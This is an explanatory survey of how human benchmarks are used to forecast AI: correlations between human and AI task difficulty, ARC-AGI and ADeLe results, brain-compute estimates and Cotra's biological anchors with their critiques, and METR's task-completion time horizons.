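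Every model answered fewer questions correctly as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for one model family on addition. Yet the models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however low. None of the LLaMA models, made by Meta, reached 60% even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The exception was science, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when someone types "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeeds when they type "3913 + 92 =".

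Zhou and colleagues suspected that developers had caused some of this by adding more difficult material to the training text and by penalising answers that sounded uncertain. The newer models almost never declined to answer, so wrong answers replaced refusals. When volunteers checked the models' answers, they reliably caught wrong ones only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

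Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave this unevenness its usual name, the "jagged technological frontier", in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. On another task, a business problem that required reading interview notes alongside a spreadsheet, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. All the tasks were ordinary consulting work, and their difficulty for people did not indicate which one GPT-4 would get wrong. The researchers had chosen that task because GPT-4 failed it, so the experiment does not show how much of a consultant's job GPT-4 can't do.

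Those models are now outdated, but the pattern persisted for a while in newer ones. In a supplement to their study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, answering hard questions well and easy ones badly. Because they picked the examples by hand, the examples can't be used to calculate an error rate. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems in 2026 and found that performance varied more between abilities than between model families. AI abilities are therefore still uneven, and different companies' models seem to share some of the same strengths and weaknesses.

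### Gaps that closed within months

Some researchers have looked for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, contains only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. In May 2025 the best AI score on it was 3.0%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0%.

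In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, but the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test was released. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

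Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The foundation treats this harness as the fair basis for comparing models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on the same test with another harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference therefore came from the software around the model.

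Models that could pass professional exams failed at puzzles that ordinary adults solve. One of these two gaps nearly closed in 16 months, and the other shrank by more than half in about six. Forecasters are therefore likely to be wrong if they treat the things that people find easy and AI currently cannot do as lasting limits. The new scores are harder to interpret, because developers know these tests and can train on similar puzzles, so part of the gain may be practice. The tests also cannot show how common such gaps are, because their designers chose tasks that had a gap. The designers have, however, found a new gap each time machines improved on an old test.

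### Splitting difficulty into separate demands

The same share of people may get two questions wrong for different reasons. One question may depend on an obscure fact and the other on a long chain of logic, and a model trained on much of the internet will probably do better on the first. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) rates such demands separately. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information, and five cover broad fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is, which matters for the reasons McCoy and colleagues gave, and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

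In a preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a well-known test of whether a child understands false beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. The question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. Paying people to rate thousands of questions on 18 scales would be expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o apply their written instructions to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

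The researchers then placed 15 language models on the same scales. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they sorted the questions by how much natural science each one needed, leaving out any that demanded more of another ability. The model's ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3. Prunty and colleagues compare this kind of measure to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres. This predicts the next jump better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

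The ratings can explain scores that look inconsistent. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It scored 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard versions of an olympiad mathematics test, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. These benchmarks are all presented as tests of reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were rated between 4.2 and 4.5, while a typical GSM8K question needs no more than level 2 and a hard olympiad question may need level 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier olympiad test, but it also requires knowledge of the natural and applied sciences, and the model did slightly worse on it.

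Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model to estimate its chance of answering a given question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The average, weighted towards the better models, was 0.84 for new questions from tasks the predictor had seen, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model that they fine-tuned on the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on new ones. The ADeLe predictions were well calibrated, differing from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

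People wrote the scales, so these results support describing difficulty in human terms. They do not show that the same questions are hard for people and machines, because each predictor learned from its own model's results how much each demand mattered. For the same reason, a new model has to take the test before anyone can predict its other results this way. A forecaster could still guess a future model's abilities and compare them with a job's demands, which is more specific than guessing whether the model will be "smarter".

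The 15 models are old. The strongest, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the set has very few questions at the highest level to separate stronger models. In the preprint, predictions for reasoning models also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. On the benchmarks the researchers rated undemanding throughout, GPT-4o answered 89% to 99% of questions correctly. This suggests that by 2024 models were closer to having a range of easy questions on which users could rely on them, though they still made some errors.

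### Why some studies find a correlation and others do not

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ADeLe, argues that the errors of people and AI do correlate, provided researchers find a good measure of difficulty. It cites the 2024 results on sums and anagrams, and evidence that models fail more often at tasks that take people longer. The condition makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone can blame a missing correlation on a poor measure.

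Many of the published correlations are moderate. *RIDE* (2025) compared ratings of competition mathematics problems with the average accuracy of language models. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on text-processing tasks in several languages, and *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used school test questions. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement between people and models, and 0 means no relation.

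| Study | Tasks | Measure of human difficulty | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Five kinds of question, from trivial to nearly impossible | Mostly a property of the question, matched to what people expect | 32 models, 2020–2023 | High, with one exception |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | 414 school mathematics questions | Share of adults who failed | ChatGPT 3.5 | None |
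| *RIDE* | Competition mathematics | Ratings from a competition website | Average of the tested models | 0.52 |
| *HUME* | 19 pairings of a task with a language | People's scores on the same tasks | Nine models, including GPT-5 | 0.30 to 0.57 |
| *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* | School test questions | Share of test-takers who succeeded | Several families and sizes | Varies by subject; 0.32 to 0.56 in the best set |

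Differences in the range of tasks explain a good deal of the disagreement. In their addition test, Zhou and colleagues lengthened one kind of problem from single digits to 100 digits. Little else changes, and any imperfect solver will start to fail at some length. School mathematics questions differ in topic, wording and what the solver has to remember. Many adults fail a trigonometry question because they have forgotten the formula, which is unlikely to be ChatGPT's problem, so human difficulty in that test may partly reflect how long ago people left school. A forecaster who has seen a model add 20-digit numbers can expect it to do worse with 80 digits, but adults' trouble with trigonometry is a poor guide to the model's.

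Averaging also makes a trend look cleaner. Zhou and colleagues plotted their results in 30 bands of difficulty and averaged over 15 ways of wording each request, which smooths out much of the scatter between single questions. A clear trend across bands can still predict an individual answer badly. Measurement error probably matters less. Dreyfuss and Raux had about 40 answers to each question, so their estimate of the share of people who failed it could easily be off by seven or eight percentage points. That would weaken a strong correlation but not remove it.

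Some studies that appear to find no link between human and AI difficulty measure something other than failure on the task. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed about pupils' short answers and how well a model's marks agreed with theirs. Markers disagree when the marking guide is vague or the answer is ambiguous, while a model may fail because of a child's spelling. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to estimate how hard questions were for students. The models underestimated the difficulty of most questions and agreed with one another more than with the students' results. This shows that the models are poor judges of human difficulty, but they could still fail on the same questions as the students.

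A correlation also needs a mixture of successes and failures, and a model that gets nearly everything right has too few failures. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes this problem when language models are used as stand-ins for exam candidates. Nearly all of the simulated candidates answer the easy questions correctly, so their answers can't show which of those questions are harder.

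*The Shared Word* (2026) compares weak and strong models on the same Dutch word puzzles, grouped by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgments had missed and 47% of those that all three had got right. Models generally did better where people agreed on the right answer, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed. The researchers reviewed these puzzles by hand and found no single reason for the model's success. It seemed better at producing possible answers and choosing among them. Even when tasks get harder in the same order for people and machines, a strong enough model can solve most of what a group of people could not, so their failure is weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

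## The human brain as proof of possibility and as an estimate of computing needs

People's successes are better evidence about future machines than people's failures, because anything a brain has done is something a physical object can do. Some forecasters have also tried to use the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They estimate how much computing the brain does, then work out when computers will do as much at an affordable price.

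### What a working brain proves

The argument from existence goes as follows, where X might be learning a language or proving a theorem.

1. A human brain does X.
2. A human brain is a physical system that runs on about 20 watts.
3. Therefore a physical system can do X on about 20 watts.
4. X requires nothing that only living tissue can provide.
5. Therefore a machine could do X.

Line 4 is the bridging assumption, and its plausibility depends on X. If X is proving theorems, it is hard to see what living tissue would add, since a proof is valid whoever or whatever writes it. If X is feeling pain, many philosophers would not accept line 4. Forecasters mostly care about tasks whose results other people can check, and few people dispute the argument for those tasks. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks nearly every other use of the brain in forecasting but accepts this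 one. Brains show that the problem has a solution, and people keep working on it, so someone will probably find a solution.

The human brain suggests that human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't show how to build it. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared natural and human designs. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to make. Eyes are still sharper, smaller and cheaper than cameras. AI may likewise reach the brain's abilities by a different route, without matching its 20-watt power use. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, puts the power needed to train a language model at tens of megawatts, about a million times what a brain uses. He suspects the difference comes from digital chips, which use energy to make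 every step fast and reliable, while neurons work with slow and unreliable steps.

The brain's existence also doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive, since the argument was just as good in 1950 as it is now. Yudkowsky points out that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but not when they would arrive, and that some still thought they were 50 years away two years beforehand.

The human brain does not set an upper limit on intelligence. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever the brain does to recognise a face in an instant must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps in a second. The brain must also fit in a skull and run on energy from food, so it is unlikely to be the best possible mathematician.

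### Why not simply extend the trend?

Many forecasters ignore the brain and start from what AI can do now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this approach works well for tasks machines already do at some minimal level and badly for tasks they can't do at all.

Erdil cites as evidence several forecasts that went wrong in the same way. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, but deep learning soon produced systems whose workings nobody had specified. In the late 2010s, economists described AI as a way of lowering the cost of prediction, and soon afterward it began to write and draw. A 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions about a text.

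Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be profitable, so 4.6% of all tasks would be automated. With savings of about 15% on each, he estimated that economic output would rise by less than 1% over ten years. Erdil finds this reasonable for better versions of 2024's language models, but he expects ten years of research to produce something else.

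For the tasks that machines cannot yet do, Erdil would start from the brain, much as Steinhardt suggested starting from what people do well and machines do badly. This approach would have pointed to programming in 2016, but also in 1956, decades too early. Erdil also chose his own examples, and most of them extended a description of what AI was like, which is easier to get wrong than a measured quantity. Cotra made the related point to Filan that people who extend the trend can't agree on what to plot. Someone who counts automated jobs may conclude that AI has done 0.1% of the work and needs another thousand years, while someone who counts abilities such as vision, hearing and language may conclude that it is nearly finished. Part of the brain's appeal was that it gave forecasters a numerical estimate of the computing power AI would need.

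### How much computing a brain does

The estimate is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per second measures how fast a system processes information, and total FLOP measures how much computation was used to train it.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing speed. The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. The brain has at least 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and imitating that might take 1 to 10 floating-point operations (FLOP), which gives a total of roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated processing internally, but there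 are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so imitating each neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as imitating a synapse to make up most of the total.

Another method takes a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information to calculate the maximum number of operations that 20 watts could power. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He is a philosopher by training and says that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

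His figures estimate how much computing power would be enough "given the right software". In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 400 times his central estimate, but nobody had the software to make it think like a person.

### Thirty years of brain time

In machine learning, training produces the program, so the next step is to estimate how much computing goes into training a person. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and adulthood.

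Developers have already trained models with more than the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for a human lifetime. The research organisation Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 lifetimes. Its estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 460 lifetimes. These ratios depend on Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it does 10¹³, training GPT-3 in 2020 already took more than a lifetime's computation. If it does 10¹⁷, training GPT-4 took only a fifth of a lifetime's computation, and training Grok-3 took less than five lifetimes' worth.

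If the central figure is right, a shortage of training computation no longer explains why a machine can't do something a person can. Erdil lists what should be sufficient for any mental task people perform: the brain's processing speed, a lifetime's training computation, a lifetime's data, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He thinks developers have the first three for most tasks but lack the algorithm. His conclusion holds only if the brain estimate is roughly correct and the data are the right kind. For example, a model trained on plenty of text about riding a bicycle may still lack the kind of data it needs to learn to ride one.

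The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ also leaves out whatever evolution contributed. An infant is born with a learning system that took hundreds of millions of years to develop.

Erdil tries to estimate the chance that AI developers will find an algorithm to match the brain's by 2030. He puts the total computing they have used at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and the most that evolution could have used at 10⁴⁵. He then assumes that developers are equally likely to find the algorithm at each factor of ten in between. A thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover three of those 15 to 19 factors of ten, for a chance of about 20%, which he halves to allow for the model being wrong. He thinks the true chance is well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training. The brain contributes only the upper end of the range. If that end were 10³⁵, the same thousandfold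 increase would give a chance of between a third and 60%.

### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020 Cotra used this kind of reasoning in a long report for Open Philanthropy on when "transformative AI" might arrive. She defined this as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. As a proxy for its arrival, she asked when some developer could afford to train a single model capable of this.

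Her six "biological anchors" are alternative guesses at how much computing it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | Part of 65% |
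| Genome | The brain's speed, and the size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | Part of 65% |
| Long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | Part of 65% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all our ancestors since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gives the most weight to the three horizon anchors. She supposed that the model would have to run at about ten times the brain's speed, because human designs tend to be about a hundred times worse than nature's, but the model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which saves a factor of ten. She used the speed to estimate how many parameters the model would have (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the number of parameters to estimate how many pieces of feedback it would need. She also had to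 decide how long the model must act before its performance can be judged, since a longer wait means that each piece of feedback requires more computing. A language model gets feedback after each word, while a program that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and it takes years to see whether an animal has reproduced.

Cotra first weighted the anchors equally, then adjusted the weights. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because models had always taken longer than people to learn a task. She had also raised its median far above the raw 10²⁴, partly because human designs are less efficient and partly because, if so little computing were enough, someone would probably have built transformative AI already. She gave the genome anchor less weight because nobody builds models that way. She assigned the last 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was much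 too low.

These weights are probabilities that a given hypothesis is true, so the anchors shouldn't be expected to agree. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the reviewer dislikes this approach and prefers a single model with two levels of training. The outer level represents evolution or researchers trying out designs, and the inner level represents what each brain or network learns.

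To convert estimates of the FLOP required into dates, Cotra estimated how fast training would become affordable. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing required every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. She also expected spending on training to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her combined forecast gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

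### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky had seen this kind of forecast before. In 1988, Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

According to Yudkowsky, correcting the number would not have fixed the forecast, because brains and machines use computation too differently for one to indicate what the other needs. He compares the forecast to one based on energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this would be absurd because they know something about how food powers neurons and electricity powers chips. They know much less about how either system turns computation into thought, so comparing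 brains and machines by computation seems more reasonable than it is.

The objection is stronger against Moravec than against Cotra, because Moravec had no measured relationship between computation and machine ability. By 2020 researchers had found that language models improve predictably as developers use more computation in training. But Cotra still needed to link some point on that trend to the human mind, and only the brain estimate provided that link.

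Yudkowsky also argued that estimates based on present methods are usually too high. Building a mind takes less computing as the builders learn more, and knowledge is rarely lost. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but he thought her allowance was far too small. It implied that methods had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, someone with 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing should have been able to match any AI of 2021, which he found unbelievable.

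If the estimates are too high, they could still serve as an upper limit on how long AI will take. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report partly on these grounds, pointing out on his blog, Cold Takes, that even some of the extreme anchors would probably become affordable this century. The evolution anchor looks like the safest limit, and Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, got a somewhat lower one, 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether the anchor is a limit, because rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' environment as well as their nervous systems, and Cotra's figure leaves out the environment.

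### Where the date went wrong

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks Cotra got most of the difficult things right, since progress came largely from more computing and was fairly smooth, and her predictions for spending and chip prices were close. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, now that most forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

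He traces the error mainly to algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, according to Epoch's data. Forecasters combine better algorithms and more computing into one measure, called effective compute. Under Cotra's assumptions it would have grown 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task. Her adjustment therefore made the estimate less accurate, though even the unadjusted rate,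 an efficiency gain of about 70% a year, was too low.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows each year. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range was about 10³⁵, a trillion times more. Effective compute would cover that gap in about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow. The choice of anchor matters less. Going from the short-horizon figure to the long-horizon one, a factor of 100,000, adds nine years at the slower rate and five at the faster one. When John Crox, who reviewed a 2023 update of the model, put in Epoch's numbers, the model gave 2030.

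So the largest known error was in a trend about computers and had nothing to do with the brain, but the brain figures could still be wrong. Nobody has trained a transformative model yet, so nobody knows how much training one takes, and Alexander allows that the anchors may have been lucky. There is a little evidence against the lowest one, the lifetime anchor. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year after 2020, Grok-3's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years.

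Alexander gives Yudkowsky a mixed score. Yudkowsky expected that a new paradigm might replace deep learning, and none has. But he also reasoned, in what now looks like good advice, that AI would come before the 2050s either way, because researchers would look for something faster if deep learning was going to be slow.

Yudkowsky's supporters replied that this is too generous to the method. They argued that a chain of rough guesses can give a decent answer when each is off by a factor of two or so, since some errors cancel out, but not when one of the guesses is unrelated to the thing being estimated. Averaging several such guesses doesn't help. They pointed to the evolution anchor, where nematode worms do more than 90% of the computing. What an individual worm computes has little to do with how people became intelligent, and they took its inclusion as a reason to distrust the rest of the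 report. They also objected that progress since 2024 has come partly from letting models work for longer on each answer, which Cotra's training totals leave out.

The criticism about the worms is fair, but it applies to only one anchor, which has a 10% weight. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. This doesn't refute the critics, because a stable forecast can still rest on a bad assumption. It is harder to say that Yudkowsky's forecast beat Cotra's, since he gave so few numbers. In his earlier review, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander could find only a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

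Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. By then she was judging models by the length of the tasks they could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecasting model with the same change. It still estimates how much effective compute a given ability requires, but the estimate is based on measured performance on coding tasks instead of on the brain.

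### A hundred million words

Cotra discounted the lifetime anchor because machines learn more slowly than people, and the difference is large in language. Ganguli estimates that a person encounters about 100 million words, while developers train a large language model on about ten trillion, or 100,000 times as many. A person would need some 240,000 years to read that many words.

Together with the training totals, these figures support Yudkowsky's claim that the two systems use computation differently. A brain that does 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years and encounters 10⁸ words does 10¹⁶ FLOP per word, or about ten seconds of work by the whole brain. A model with GPT-4's training budget and ten trillion words does about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per word, 5,000 times less. The totals are within a factor of 20 of each other, but the person learns from far fewer words and does far more processing for each one. Much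 of the brain's work also goes into seeing, moving and breathing, so the comparison per word makes the model look more efficient than it is.

Part of the gap may come from counting only words, since people also see and touch what the words describe. Ganguli doubts that this explains much, because children born blind learn to talk, and it is unclear how watching more scenes would help anyone discover quantum mechanics. He puts more weight on teaching. Adults give children material in a sensible order, and children run their own small experiments. A model in its first stage of training instead has to guess the next word in random passages, and no child could learn that way.

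Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance, but the genome has little room to store the results. Erdil estimates that the brain's learning algorithm, which has to fit in the genome, is well under 100 megabytes. That is far too small to hold what a language model learns from ten trillion words, so children must inherit mostly a good way of learning. The model also learns much more than any child does, including dozens of languages and a fair amount of law and medicine, so it is unclear how many of those words it needs just to learn English.

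Forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the gap. Those who expect training to go on much as it does now should treat the lifetime figure as too low, as Cotra did, and should worry about running out of text. But a forecaster who expects researchers to find a better way of learning can apply the existence argument again, because four-year-olds prove that a physical system can learn to talk without an internet's worth of text. A machine that learned as a child does would need so much less data that the cost of training today's models would be a poor guide to the cost of building it.

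## Human working time as a measure of AI ability

When Cotra stopped basing her forecasts on the brain, she turned to another human reference point, the time a skilled person takes to finish a task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, popularized this measure in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This measure relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines.

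### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer could score automatically. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30.

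Next they timed people on the tasks. These were professionals with about five years' experience on average, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The researchers discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the rest, which for times of one hour and four hours is two hours. They also had each AI agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands, attempt each task about eight times. Then they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

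success probability = logistic(β × (log horizon − log task time)).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%, so an agent has an even chance on tasks exactly as long as its horizon. The parameter β (beta) sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use by hand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

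odds of success = (horizon ÷ task time)^β.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 4 hours divided by 1 hour is also 4, so β is 1. On a 16-hour task the odds are 4 ÷ 16, or 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of success. On a 2-hour task the chance is 67%. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes, although nobody has measured the agent at that level.

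### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the time humans take on a task explains about 80% of the variation in AI's average success across tasks, which is a correlation of about −0.9. This is much stronger than most of the links between human and machine difficulty in other tests. The tasks take humans between one second and 30 hours, and this wide range probably strengthens the correlation, as it did for sums of very different lengths.

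In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs and 228 tasks, using a curve that could bend. They found a weaker relation between human working time and difficulty for AIs in part of the range. Between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for the AIs however long they took people. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

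The recordings of people at work suggest one possible reason. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in their times may therefore be a poor indication of how hard the work was.

In fields other than software, the time a task takes humans can be almost unrelated to whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success at them, though price should roughly follow the hours involved.

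### From two seconds to 16 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated later models' horizons on an expanded set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table includes some of those estimates and two models that METR measured later.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
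| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

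The longest horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. On the older set of tasks, METR had estimated the last two doubling times at 165 and 109 days. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured pace of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

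In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate this correction, while the value for Opus 4.6 includes it. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

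A 16-hour horizon means only that the model has an even chance of succeeding at software tasks of a certain kind that take people 16 hours. The model doesn't necessarily work for 16 hours itself, since agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. Nor does the horizon mean that the model resembles a person who can do 16 hours of work. A programmer who can finish a two-day project can nearly always finish a half-hour one too, and can also make coffee. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes.

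### Why the unit helps with forecasting

An ordinary test becomes useless for tracking progress once models answer nearly everything correctly. Human working time has no such ceiling, because METR can add longer tasks and keep the same unit. No single test could usefully compare GPT-2 with Opus 4.6, but this scale covers both. The unit also lets a forecaster describe a future system in familiar terms, such as having an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month.

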